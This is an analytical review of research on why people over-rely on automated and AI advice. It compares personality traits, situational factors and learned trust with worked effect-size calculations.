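Larger samples may still find real effects of personality on over-reliance. A non-significant result from 150 people cannot rule out a correlation of 0.1 or even 0.2, and some of the larger studies did find associations. The fractions experiment found one for need for cognition. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, overreliers scored lower on neuroticism and on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider opinions different from one's own. Both p-values were below 0.001, which with 526 people implies correlations of at least about 0.14 in magnitude.

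The larger studies also limit how strong such effects can be. In the flood-barrier experiment, the largest Big Five coefficient for following advice was −0.14, for agreeableness. Treated as a correlation, it has a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to −0.04, so agreeableness could explain up to about 5% of the variance. Hass's near-zero results for eleven traits make a true correlation as high as 0.30 very unlikely for any of them. Most of the traits in these studies could still have observed correlations of up to about 0.2, which would explain 4% of the variance.

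Correcting for measurement error could raise these figures, but it requires even larger samples. *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019) applied the same simulation approach to corrected correlations and found that a typical study needs about 490 people, roughly twice as many as for uncorrected ones.

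## How large situation and design effects are by comparison

Agreeableness explained about 2% of the variance in following advice in the flood-barrier experiment. Whether that is small depends on how much other causes explain. An experimenter can make an aid less accurate, shorten the time for a decision or ask for an answer before showing the advice, and each change can affect reliance. But studies of situations often report results on a different scale from studies of traits, which can make the situation look more powerful than it is.

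### The aid and the task

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an "influence model" of how much people depend on automation, which Wickens developed with other colleagues. Its four factors are aid accuracy, task difficulty, transparency (how well a person can understand what the aid is doing and why) and degree of automation (whether the aid only diagnoses a problem or also recommends what to do).

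People have less reason to check an aid that is usually right, so they may miss its rare errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 193 people, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The aid gave accurate information 90% of the time for some participants and 65% for others. Average trust was 3.14 out of 5 with the better aid and 2.30 with the worse one. But aid accuracy had no significant overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. It made a difference only among those who could see how the aid had calculated its scores, who rejected 65% of the better aid's wrong recommendations and 76% of the worse aid's.

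People who find a problem hard may rely on an aid more, but aids also tend to make more errors on hard problems, and people who notice the errors may rely on the aid less. Pharmer and colleagues had 56 students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with an aid that recommended turns. The students followed 80.6% of its recommendations on easy problems, 73.4% on medium ones and 64.3% on hard ones. The researchers had expected students to follow the aid more on harder problems. But they had programmed the aid to be wrong more often on those problems (0%, 27% and 41% of the time, from easy to hard), so the students may have been reacting to its errors.

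In another experiment, difficulty made people more vulnerable to wrong advice. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked people to sort shapes into circles and ellipses. On hard shapes, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice. On easy ones, it was 4 points lower. Beliefs about difficulty may matter too. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwark and others in which people used an aid more when the task was labeled difficult, whether or not it was.

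Transparency has no consistent effect either. In the vehicle experiment, showing the aid's calculations helped people use its correct advice but did not help them reject its wrong advice. Pharmer and colleagues showed half of their students how confident the aid was in each recommendation. These students followed 60.6% of its wrong recommendations and the others followed 51.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also notes that more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

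The fourth factor is the degree of automation. An aid that recommends an action leaves a person with less to do than one that only reports a diagnosis. This improves performance while the aid works but makes a failure more damaging. The ship and vehicle experiments both used aids that recommended actions, so neither shows how large this effect is.

### Time pressure, the order of advice and accountability

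Workload and time pressure leave people with less time to check advice. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) also suggest that people treat advice as a starting point and, when rushed, stop adjusting away from it too soon. Their participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, and others had no clock. An AI recommended a wrong or second-best medicine 40% of the time, and the researchers counted agreement with either as over-reliance.

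When the advice came with the puzzle, time pressure raised over-reliance from 0.41 to 0.59, a statistically significant increase. When people answered first and then saw the advice, over-reliance rose only from 0.36 to 0.44. In a third group, which saw a random mix of early advice, late advice and no advice, it fell from 0.50 to 0.44. The study therefore does not show that time pressure increases over-reliance in general.

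The same figures show that the order of advice matters under time pressure. Someone who has already answered has their own view to compare with the AI's. Under time pressure, the overreliance rate was 0.44 when people answered before seeing the AI's advice and 0.59 when they saw the advice first. Without time pressure, the rates were 0.36 and 0.41, which is not a significant difference.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a smaller effect of time pressure. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their decision on 17.7% of the pairs shown for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those shown for 10. One reason is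 that hurried first answers were less accurate, so they differed from the system's more often. Participants did not accept the system's errors significantly more often under time pressure, but the system made only two errors at each time limit.

Confidence in the first answer made a larger difference. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had been guessing and 7% if they had felt certain. Confidence explains about 7% of the variance in these single decisions, as calculated from the published counts. Some of this effect may come from differences between people, or from some faces being harder than others.

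Telling people they were legally responsible for a decision did not significantly increase their checking in the first task of Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues' *Check the box!* (2023), though the prospect of having to defend a decision should also encourage checking. In the study, 93 people selected job applicants using a dashboard that contained some errors. The researchers told one group that they were legally responsible, warned another that the system could make errors, and gave a third only general information. In the first task, the responsible group opened an average of 10.5 pages of detail about applicants, compared with 8.3 in the group with general information and 15.2 in the group with the warning. All three groups chose about equally good applicants.

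Earlier experiments in flight simulators found that responsibility reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that holding people responsible for how they decide may work better than holding them responsible for the result. They also note that participants in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the other groups may have felt responsible too. The null result is also weak evidence because, with about 30 people in each group, the experiment would miss a standardised difference of 0.5 about half the time.

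The length of an experiment can also affect over-reliance. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and name each person's occupation with help from an AI. In most groups, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five biographies, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. People may have grown tired or come to trust the AI more. An experiment with 50 tasks may therefore find more over-reliance than one with ten, even with similar participants.

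### Meta-analyses of trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) compares how strongly trust is related to human factors and to automation factors. In studies that reported correlations, the average correlation with trust was 0.16 for human factors and 0.41 for automation factors, or about 3% and 17% of the variance. In studies that compared groups or conditions, however, the average standardised differences were almost equal, at 0.49 for human factors and 0.53 for automation factors. The correlations may differ more because some studies ask the same people to rate both the system and their trust in it. There were too few results on environmental factors, such as the task and the setting, to calculate an average.

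*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports that, in a meta-analysis of trust in robots by Hancock and others, the robot and its performance had the strongest association with trust. A later meta-analysis, *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), is about trust between people, so it does not update the comparison for machines.

None of these averages measures over-reliance. In the vehicle experiment, aid accuracy explained 26% of the variance in trust by the paper's measure, but the same calculation gives about 1% for rejecting wrong advice. Comparing the 26% with a trait's effect on behaviour would greatly overstate the situation's importance.

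### Putting a situational effect on the trait scale

A fair comparison requires the same kind of outcome and the same scale. The time-pressure result from Swaroop and colleagues is suitable because it measures over-reliance and compares separate groups of people. The figures below are calculated from the published means and standard errors. The group size used, about 46, is inferred from the paper's statistical tests.

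The first step is to find how much people differed within each group:

standard deviation = standard error × √(number of people) = 0.04 × √46 ≈ 0.27

Dividing the difference between the groups by this figure gives the standardised difference, d:

d = (0.59 − 0.41) ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.67

With two groups of equal size, d converts to a correlation:

r = d ÷ √(d² + 4) = 0.67 ÷ √4.45 ≈ 0.32

Squaring this correlation gives about 10% of the variance. The estimate is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.49, which corresponds to 1% to 24% of the variance.

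The table applies the same conversion to other comparisons between groups. An asterisk marks differences that the researchers found statistically significant.

| Change in the situation | Outcome | d | r | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure, advice first (Swaroop and colleagues) | Overreliance | 0.67\* | 0.32 | 10% |
| Time pressure, advice after a first answer (Swaroop and colleagues) | Overreliance | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2% |
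| Advice first instead of second, with time pressure (Swaroop and colleagues) | Overreliance | 0.49\* | 0.24 | 6% |
| Advice first instead of second, without time pressure (Swaroop and colleagues) | Overreliance | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1% |
| More accurate aid, calculations visible (Gegoff and colleagues) | Accepting wrong advice | 0.43\* | 0.21 | 4% |
| Aid shows its confidence (Pharmer and colleagues) | Following wrong advice | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
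| Warning about errors (Kupfer and colleagues) | Pages of detail opened | 0.67\* | 0.32 | 10% |
| Legal responsibility (Kupfer and colleagues) | Pages of detail opened | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1% |

These effects explain between 1% and 10% of the variance. The strongest clearly exceed the 2% that agreeableness explains, but several are no larger than a typical trait effect. The strongest may also be exaggerated, since small samples inflate significant results for situations as well as traits. For instance, the group warned about errors differed significantly from the group given general information in only four of the 18 comparisons of checking behaviour.

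### Why partial eta squared is not comparable

Many experiments on automation put every participant through every condition and report partial eta squared. The number looks like explained variance, but in these designs it leaves out stable differences between people:

partial eta squared = variation due to the condition ÷ (variation due to the condition + inconsistency in how people react to it)

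Suppose 40 people use an aid both with and without time pressure. In each condition, their overreliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Time pressure raises the rates by 10 points on average, and the individual changes also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standardised difference is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4, which converts to about 4% of the variance. Partial eta squared, however, is 0.51, which could be misread as half of the variance. If everyone's rate rose by exactly 10 points, partial eta squared would be 1, although the average effect would be no larger.

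The denominator of a squared trait correlation includes all the differences between people, because those are what a trait is supposed to explain. Partial eta squared removes these differences from the denominator. The next table shows how much this matters in real experiments. Its second column of figures keeps the differences between people, either because the paper reports a statistic that includes them or because the figure was converted from d.

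| Effect | Partial eta squared | With differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong advice on response time (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) | 55% | 4% |
| Aid accuracy on correct answers (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) | 24% | 2% |
| Task difficulty on following advice (Pharmer and colleagues) | 28% | 9% |
| Having an aid on accuracy (*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*) | 14% | 2% |

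The partial figures in the last two rows were calculated from the published F values. On the same scale, the situation was about twice as important as agreeableness. Comparing the 55% with the 2% for agreeableness would make it seem more than 25 times as important, because those two figures are on different scales.

### Strong manipulations and ordinary variation

Experimenters choose conditions that they expect to make a difference. They compare an aid that is right 65% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, not 88% with 90%. They also usually put equal numbers of people in each condition, which maximises the variance that a given difference can explain. If p is the share of people under time pressure, then

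explained variance = p(1 − p)d² ÷ (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

With half of the people under time pressure and d at 0.67, time pressure explains the 10% above. In a workplace where only one person in ten was under the same pressure, it would explain about 4%. It would affect each of those people just as much, but it would explain less of the differences between employees.

Traits, by contrast, vary only as much as the participants do, and most people are near the average. A researcher could make a trait look stronger by recruiting only extreme cases, as Parasuraman and colleagues did in their study of the DBH gene. If agreeableness correlates with following advice at −0.14, people two standard deviations above the average in agreeableness and people two standard deviations below it would differ by about 0.57 standard deviations in how much they follow advice. That converts to a correlation of 0.27 in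 size and 7% of the variance, which is not far from the 10% for time pressure.

Measurement error also makes traits look less important relative to situations, because researchers know exactly who had a countdown clock but can only estimate how agreeable someone is. If the short agreeableness scale in the flood-barrier experiment had a score reliability of 0.57, correcting for that alone would change the coefficient from −0.14 to −0.19 and the explained variance from 2% to 3%. Noise in the behavioural score weakens both trait and situation effects.

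The evidence for situations is better in one respect, because random assignment shows that time pressure caused the extra over-reliance. A correlation with agreeableness could come from something else agreeable people have in common.

Even a fair comparison would not show that the situation explains all the variance that traits do not. If time pressure explains 10% of the variance, the other 90% comes from luck, other features of the situation, and differences between people that the questionnaires may have missed.

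### How strong the famous situational effects are

Psychologists had a similar argument about personality in general. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, critics based their case against traits on the claim that traits' correlations with behaviour seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40. Some of them concluded that behaviour must depend mainly on the situation.

Critics of trait research had calculated how much traits explained but assumed that the situation explained the rest. The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer challenged this assumption in *Behavior as a Function of the Situation* (1983) by converting the results of some of the most famous experiments on the power of situations to correlations. In one, students at a religious seminary passed a person who appeared to need help. The students usually helped if they were not in a hurry and rarely helped if they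 were, according to W. W. Norton's *The Power of the Situation*. In another, Stanley Milgram's research on obedience, an experimenter told people to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.42, or 13% to 18% of the variance, so the best-known situational effects were about as strong as the supposed upper limit for traits.

This defence works less well for traits in research on automation. The correlation of 0.32 for time pressure is close to those in the famous experiments, but the largest Big Five coefficient for following advice, −0.14, is less than half the supposed limit for traits. Funder and Ozer's finding that a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 can be important does not imply that a smaller one is.

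*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) calls the practice of squaring correlations misleading. Here, squaring makes the difference look larger. A correlation of 0.32 is a little over twice as large as one of 0.14, but it explains about five times as much variance (10% versus 2%).

In the alien puzzles, time pressure raised acceptance of poor advice by 18 percentage points. If agreeableness had a coefficient of −0.14 in the same experiment, people one standard deviation above the average would accept poor advice about 8 points less often than people one standard deviation below it. Time pressure would have the larger effect, but an employer might care about both.

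### Strong situations

In a strong situation, the demands lead nearly everyone to act alike, whatever their traits. At a red traffic light, for example, cautious and impatient drivers both stop. An amber light is a weaker situation that leaves them more choice, so their behaviour differs more.

If a program won't accept a prescription until the doctor has calculated the dose independently, careful and careless doctors will both calculate it. Their habits have more influence if they can accept the program's recommendation with a button and nobody asks for a check. Traits should therefore matter most when people have time to check but don't have to, and when the advice is neither obviously right nor obviously wrong.

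Traits explain little partly because, in some situations, nearly everyone or nearly no one accepts a wrong recommendation, which leaves little difference in behaviour to explain. A trait that multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.5 would raise acceptance from 50% to 60%, but from 95% to only about 97%. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues were near the opposite extreme, since they very rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

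A situation can have a large effect without being strong in this sense. In the alien puzzles, the standard errors for early advice were the same with and without time pressure, so people differed from one another about as much in both groups. Time pressure raised the average but left about as much variation for traits to explain.

Laboratory experiments may be fairly strong situations. Everyone gets the same instructions, often with a bonus for accuracy, and knows that researchers are recording the results. If this makes careless people more careful than usual, trait effects could be larger in the workplace. They could also be smaller there, if an employer's rules determine when people must check the automation's output.

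To test the idea, researchers need to measure the same trait in a strong and a weak situation and compare the correlations. Swaroop and colleagues measured traits with and without time pressure and found no significant correlations in either case. But with about 140 people in each condition, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.34 or more between two correlations. Lin's 2017 study found a link between conscientiousness and reliance under high workload, but high workload is hard to classify. It could be a strong situation, because it forces everyone to leave some things unchecked, or a weak one, because people can still choose what to neglect. Researchers therefore have to decide which situations are strong before they look at the trait results, for example by measuring how much people's behaviour varies in each, because otherwise they could explain any missing trait effect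 by calling the situation strong.

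## Whether over-reliance carries over between sessions and tasks

Questionnaire scores explain little of who over-relies on automation, either because people have no stable disposition to over-rely or because the questionnaires fail to measure it. Researchers can look for such a disposition without questionnaires by checking whether the people who accept more wrong advice than others today also do so next month and on a different kind of task. Consistency within one afternoon is weaker evidence, because a person who slept badly might accept wrong advice all afternoon and reject it the next day.

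### Consistency within a session

The best evidence on consistency comes from two experiments that Swaroop and colleagues ran in 2024, in which 159 and 316 people solved the puzzles about sick aliens. Many participants in their pilot studies had said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily, so the researchers expected people to be consistent. They split participants into two equal groups by overreliance rate, then tested whether a person's group in the first half of the 20-minute task predicted their group in the second half.

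It did in both experiments. In the second, the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far a set of counts departs from chance, was 19.6 for 130 people without time pressure and 16.1 for 136 people with it. Dividing by the number of people and taking the square root turns these into correlations:

without time pressure: √(19.6 ÷ 130) = 0.39

with time pressure: √(16.1 ÷ 136) = 0.34

With two equal groups, this means about 69% and 67% of people stayed in the same group, compared with 50% by chance. Splitting people into two groups also understates how consistent they were. If overreliance rates follow a bell curve, the rates in the two halves would correlate at between 0.51 and 0.57. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the score for the whole session would then have a reliability of about 0.7, so noise in the behavioural score is not the main reason traits predicted it poorly.

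Traits predicted over-reliance poorly. Swaroop and colleagues measured the Big Five, need for cognition and people's ratings of their own performance under time pressure, and found no significant correlation with over-reliance. They describe four results as marginal, with p-values between 0.051 and 0.16. With 138 people in each condition, those p-values imply correlations of about 0.12 to 0.17, or 1% to 3% of the variance. By comparison, a person's group in the first half explained 12% to 15% of the variance in their group in the second half.

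(The paper also prints values labelled r, but they don't fit the p-values. For need for cognition it gives −0.31 with a p-value of 0.10, whereas a correlation that strong among 138 people would have a p-value below 0.001. The printed values may be coefficients from a logistic regression.)

The apparent consistency in over-reliance during the session may reflect differences in skill or effort rather than an attitude to machines. Half of the AI's poor recommendations were for a medicine that worked but was second best. A person who stops at the first medicine that works will often match these recommendations without even looking at them, and so appear to over-rely on the AI. This explanation also fits the finding that people who over-relied less in the first half were more accurate than the AI in the second half, while the others were not.

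One result suggests that the situation can change who over-relies. In the first experiment, people worked in four five-minute blocks, with a countdown clock in every other block. Over-reliance in the first block predicted over-reliance in the other three among people who started with a clock (chi-squared 7.47, N = 59), but not among those who started without one (chi-squared 0.22, N = 41). Swaroop and colleagues conclude that experiencing time pressure changed people's behaviour, and note that people kept working quickly after the clock was gone.

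But that evidence is weak. The AI's first two recommendations were always right, and people took around a minute per puzzle, so someone without a clock may have seen only one or two poor recommendations in the first block. The two results correspond to correlations of 0.36 and 0.07, and with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

### Two questions with deliberately wrong advice

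If people are consistent during a session, a program could identify those who over-rely and adapt to them. In 2025, Swaroop and colleagues tested this with "probe questions", puzzles on which they had the AI give wrong advice. The 147 participants in the first experiment saw a probe every fourth puzzle for ten minutes. The researchers report that two probes were enough to classify people as overreliers or not with 92% accuracy.

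Adding response time, personality traits or general reliance on the AI left the figure at 92%. Overreliers did score significantly lower on openness and need for cognition, but both correlations were weak. For need for cognition, the p-value of 0.038 implies a correlation of about −0.17. (The printed r values don't fit the p-values in this paper either.)

The 92% figure overstates how well early over-reliance predicts later over-reliance. Swaroop and colleagues describe the outcome in their introduction as over-reliance on subsequent questions, but in their methods they define it as over-reliance on all questions in the first half, including the probes. Judging by the reported timings, a typical participant saw about six poor recommendations in that ten-minute half, so the two probes made up about a third of the score they were supposed to predict.

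If everyone had the same 50% chance of accepting each of six poor recommendations, answers to two of the six questions would still classify about 66% of people correctly, even though people would not differ in disposition.

The figure also seems to come from the best of four kinds of probe, an easy puzzle that people answered before seeing the advice. Only about 37 people saw that kind. If the program classified 34 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval would be 79% to 97%. The researchers don't describe testing the classification on new people. In their 2024 experiments, where the two halves shared no questions, the comparable figure was about 70%.

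Their second experiment in 2025 is a cleaner test. They classified 526 people by their decisions on two probes, about six minutes into the task, and then changed the kind of assistance that many of them received. Among participants who then saw the AI's advice before answering every remaining puzzle, those classified as overreliers were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, while the rest were 9 points more accurate. The two early decisions thus predicted a 12-point difference in later accuracy. As before, some of this difference may reflect skill, since people who are bad at the puzzles would both miss the AI's errors and make more of their own.

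The classification was useful, whatever it measured. Overreliers were 3 points more accurate than the AI, instead of 3 points less, if the program hid the advice whenever the AI was uncertain. The AI in the experiment was uncertain exactly when it was wrong, which would make bad advice much easier to hide than in real life. The same approach did not significantly improve accuracy across all participants.

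Need for cognition and openness were no longer significant in this experiment, despite the larger sample. This may be because the researchers now classified people by only two decisions, which is a noisy measure of over-reliance.

### From an individual trait to the task and the day

In 2024, Swaroop and colleagues called the overreliance rate an "important individual trait". In 2025, they suggested that it may not be a stable trait and may depend on the task, the form of the assistance and how a person feels that day. If so, a program would have to measure it again for every new task. No participant in either study returned for a second session or tried a different task, so the data cannot show which description is right.

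Some results from the two 2025 experiments suggest that a person's state at the time affects over-reliance. In both, overreliers reported that they had put in less effort and felt less choice about doing the task. In the larger experiment, perceived choice accounted for about 8% of the variance in who was an overrelier, and effort for about 2%. Someone who takes part only for the money might be careless throughout the session but careful at work. However, people gave these ratings after the task, so they may have been describing how they had just behaved.

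People's early experience in a session may also make them consistent. In the first experiment, participants spent ten minutes with a random mix of early advice, late advice and no advice. Non-overreliers then accepted about 22% of the AI's wrong answers, whichever kind of assistance followed. In the second, the mix lasted only about six minutes, and non-overreliers who then switched to personalised assistance accepted 41%. Swaroop and colleagues infer that the longer period had taught people to verify the advice. This is only suggestive, because it compares two experiments that defined overreliers differently.

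*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) also suggests that over-reliance develops while people use a system. Before the task, students answered questions about their need for cognition, general trust in AI, AI literacy and programming skills, and none of these measures correlated significantly with over-reliance. After the task, over-reliance correlated significantly with trust in the chatbot (0.441) and with students' own assessment of how much they had over-relied (0.355). But the p-values imply a sample of about 50, so the study could easily have missed a trait whose true correlation with over-reliance was 0.2.

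### Other tasks and later weeks

Few studies measure the same people's reliance on two tasks. Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) did so in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*. They showed 177 people 24 photographs of faces and asked them to estimate each person's age and to rate how trustworthy each face looked, from 0 to 100. After each answer, participants saw the average answer from an earlier group of people, labelled only as advice, and could revise their own.

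People's weight of advice on the age task correlated at 0.60 with their weight of advice on the trustworthiness task, so the two shared about 36% of their variance. Reasoning ability can't explain this, because it correlated with weight of advice at only −0.12 on the age task and −0.20 on the trustworthiness task.

The task still had a clear effect, as people moved on average 54% of the way towards the advice when judging age but only 39% when judging trustworthiness. A task can change how much everyone follows advice while leaving much of their ranking intact, so a strong effect of the situation doesn't rule out a stable disposition.

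However, both tasks used the same faces and procedure, in a session of about 15 minutes. Someone in a hurry could have left every first answer unchanged in both. The advice was also generally good, so the correlation shows that people were consistent in following advice, not that they consistently accepted errors.

Another way to measure consistency is to estimate how much of the variance lies between people. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, 56 engineering students each answered seven questions about the order of events in short videos. After seeing an AI's answer, they said whether, for a similar video, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate the task fully. They chose checking 59% of the time.

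Differences between people accounted for 85% of the variance that remained after the statistical model had allowed for trust and other factors (19.08 out of 22.37, with the other 3.29 coming from chance in a single choice). This is close to the 82% for asking a chatbot for complete answers in the fractions experiment, and far above the 6% to 14% implied by Riedl and Weidmann's data on deference to AI. People may be more consistent in their general policy for using AI than in how they respond to a particular piece of advice.

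These choices were only intentions, though, and students made all seven within minutes of each other, so some may have repeated their last answer. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high when a student's momentary trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale.

Evidence over longer periods is scarcer. Karvelis and colleagues had people play a lottery game twice, two weeks apart, and found that the retest reliability of following a human adviser was below 0.5. But each person played once during a brain scan and once during an EEG recording, in random order, and someone who found the scanner stressful might have treated the adviser differently there. The low reliability could therefore mean that people change over two weeks or that they respond differently to different settings.

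Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, surveyed 382 American undergraduates and interviewed 14 of them. They had expected to find four types of reliance, ranging from planned and critical use to handing over whole assignments. But all 14 interviewees described several types, depending on the task and situation. For example, a student might have AI polish sentences in one assignment and help develop ideas in another.

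Seven of the 14 participants said they used to rely heavily on AI and check little of its output. They may have changed their habits, or they may not have wanted to admit that they still did this. In the survey, accepting AI output by default was almost unrelated to checking it (a correlation of −0.09). A student could score fairly high on both by checking facts in a history essay but accepting an AI summary of a reading.

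In the interviews, students described relying on AI more for some tasks than for others. But the interviews don't show whether some students rely on it more than their peers across all tasks. Even if everyone accepts more help with summaries than with arguments, the same students could be the most reliant on AI for both.

### If-then profiles

The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that much of what is stable in personality is a pattern of responses to particular situations, in which a person does X if A happens but Y if B happens. They drew on observations of children at a summer camp. One child might often be aggressive when other children approached but rarely when an adult gave a warning, while another might do the reverse. The two could have the same average level of aggression but differ predictably in when they were aggressive.

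Over-reliance could work similarly. Suppose Ana accepts 70% of wrong medical advice and 10% of wrong arithmetic, while Ben does the reverse. Both average 40%, so a questionnaire about their general tendency to follow machines might give them the same score and thus fail to predict who makes more errors on either task. But if both show the same pattern next month, each has a stable disposition. In the variance equation, the difference between them belongs to the person-by-situation part.

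Mischel and Shoda cared more about what a situation means to a person than about its outward label. If Ana defers to the machine on medical questions because she feels she knows too little to judge, she might also defer to it on tax law. A researcher could look for such patterns in confidence, since people in the face-matching experiment accepted wrong answers much more often when they had been guessing. The researcher could measure how much each person's acceptance rises when they are unsure, then test whether the increase is similar on another task.

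The theory would explain why a trait predicts over-reliance in one experiment and not in another. But researchers could also use it to excuse any failed prediction by saying that the new task was a different situation. To avoid this, they have to show that people's patterns of over-reliance repeat.

This is harder than showing that their averages repeat, because a pattern consists of differences between scores. If two scores vary equally, the reliability of their difference is

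(average score reliability − correlation between the scores) ÷ (1 − correlation between the scores)

If the scores for medical and arithmetic advice each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.4, so a real pattern could easily seem to disappear on the second test.

### Traits as distributions of states

The psychologist William Fleeson offered a different account in 2001, after having people report their behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. The same person was outgoing at some moments and reserved at others, but people's averages over many moments were very stable. Fleeson concluded that a trait is best understood as a distribution of states, meaning how often a person behaves in each way. An extravert is outgoing more often than an introvert, but both are sometimes quiet.

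On this view, a laboratory session is one sample of a person's overreliance, which varies from day to day, so a disposition that is hard to see in one session could be obvious over a month. Suppose that 30% of the variance in people's daily overreliance rates comes from stable differences between them and 70% from changes between days. Rates from two single days would then correlate at 0.30, but averages over two sets of ten days would correlate at 0.81.

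This may explain why results from single sessions differ, but it can't fully explain why questionnaires predict over-reliance so poorly. In the same example, a perfect measure of people's long-run averages would correlate with their rate on a single day at 0.55 (the square root of 0.30). The marginal traits in the 2024 experiments correlated at about 0.15. Dividing 0.15 by 0.55 gives a correlation of 0.27 with the long-run average, so each trait would explain only about 7% of the stable differences between people.

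### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations differ in when people's overreliance rates should correlate. The last row gives the closest available evidence for each comparison. A "state of the day" means people differ consistently within a session but not from one day to the next.

| Explanation | Same task, same session | Different task, same session | Same task, weeks later | Different task, weeks later |
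|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition | High | High | High | High |
| If-then profile | High | Low | High | Low |
| State of the day | High | High | Low | Low |
| Distribution of states | High | High | Moderate, rising with more sessions | Moderate, rising with more sessions |
| Closest evidence | 0.51 to 0.57 (Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) | 0.60 (Phillips and colleagues) | Below 0.5 (Karvelis and colleagues) | – |

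The evidence fits explanations based on a person's state that day, or on a distribution of states, somewhat better than the alternatives. But only the first figure comes from a study of AI advice, and the two tasks behind the second figure were too similar to test if-then profiles well.

A better study would give the same people at least two different tasks, with an AI that is sometimes wrong, and repeat the tasks some weeks later. It wouldn't need to be very large. If each session's score had a reliability of 0.7 and people's true tendencies correlated at 0.43 between the two sessions, the observed correlation would be about 0.30. By Cohen's figures, 85 people would be enough to detect that with 80% power.

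## Reliance as a behaviour learned from experience

Someone who uses the same automated aid every working day learns how good it is. Whether they started as an enthusiast or a sceptic, after a year they have seen hundreds of its answers, including some wrong ones. If people learn from this experience how far to rely on a particular aid for a particular task, their initial dispositions should matter less over time. A personality questionnaire could then predict little about how much experienced users rely on the aid, even if it predicted a good deal about their reliance when they first used it.

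### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Researchers often divide trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is essentially the propensity to trust that a person brings to every new system. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and task difficulty. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the specific system, especially from using it. Trait questionnaires measure only dispositional trust.

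Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen compared dispositional trust with learned trust, which they call history-based trust, in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008). They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated screener. The same six trust questions, asked at different times, measured two kinds of trust that related differently to other variables. Students' perceptions of the screener explained 52% of the variance in trust beyond what its actual characteristics explained, so two people can use equally good aids and learn different things about them.

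Extraversion and propensity to trust machines still helped to predict when students in that experiment used the screener. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, reported in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) gave 253 students the option of using an automatic screener. Their trust in the screener and their feelings about it affected how they used and monitored it, but extraversion and conscientiousness had no significant effect.

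### How an optimist and a sceptic converge

Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, shows how quickly a starting disposition could fade. If a person's belief about an aid's accuracy follows a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), it is as if they had already seen *a* correct recommendations and *b* wrong ones, so their estimate of its accuracy is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each new correct recommendation adds one to *a*, and each wrong one adds one to *b*.

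Suppose an optimist's initial belief about an aid's reliability is Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 90%, and a sceptic's is Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 50%. Both then use the aid, which is right 90% of the time, and always find out whether it was right.

| Recommendations seen | Optimist's estimate | Sceptic's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 (18 right) | 27 ÷ 30 = 0.90 | 20 ÷ 24 = 0.83 | 0.07 |
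| 100 (90 right) | 99 ÷ 110 = 0.90 | 92 ÷ 104 = 0.88 | 0.02 |

The sceptic's estimate changes most at the beginning. A wrong first recommendation would lower it from 0.50 to 0.40, but a wrong one after the first 20 would lower it only from 0.83 to 0.80. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) similarly describes trust in new technology as vague and unstable at first, changing quickly with new information, then settling with experience.

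How much people's estimates change also depends on how firmly they hold their first opinion. A stubborn sceptic who starts at Beta(10, 10) also has an estimate of 0.50, but after the same 20 recommendations the estimate rises only to 0.70. A questionnaire that measures how much people trust machines, but not how sure they are, would give both sceptics the same score.

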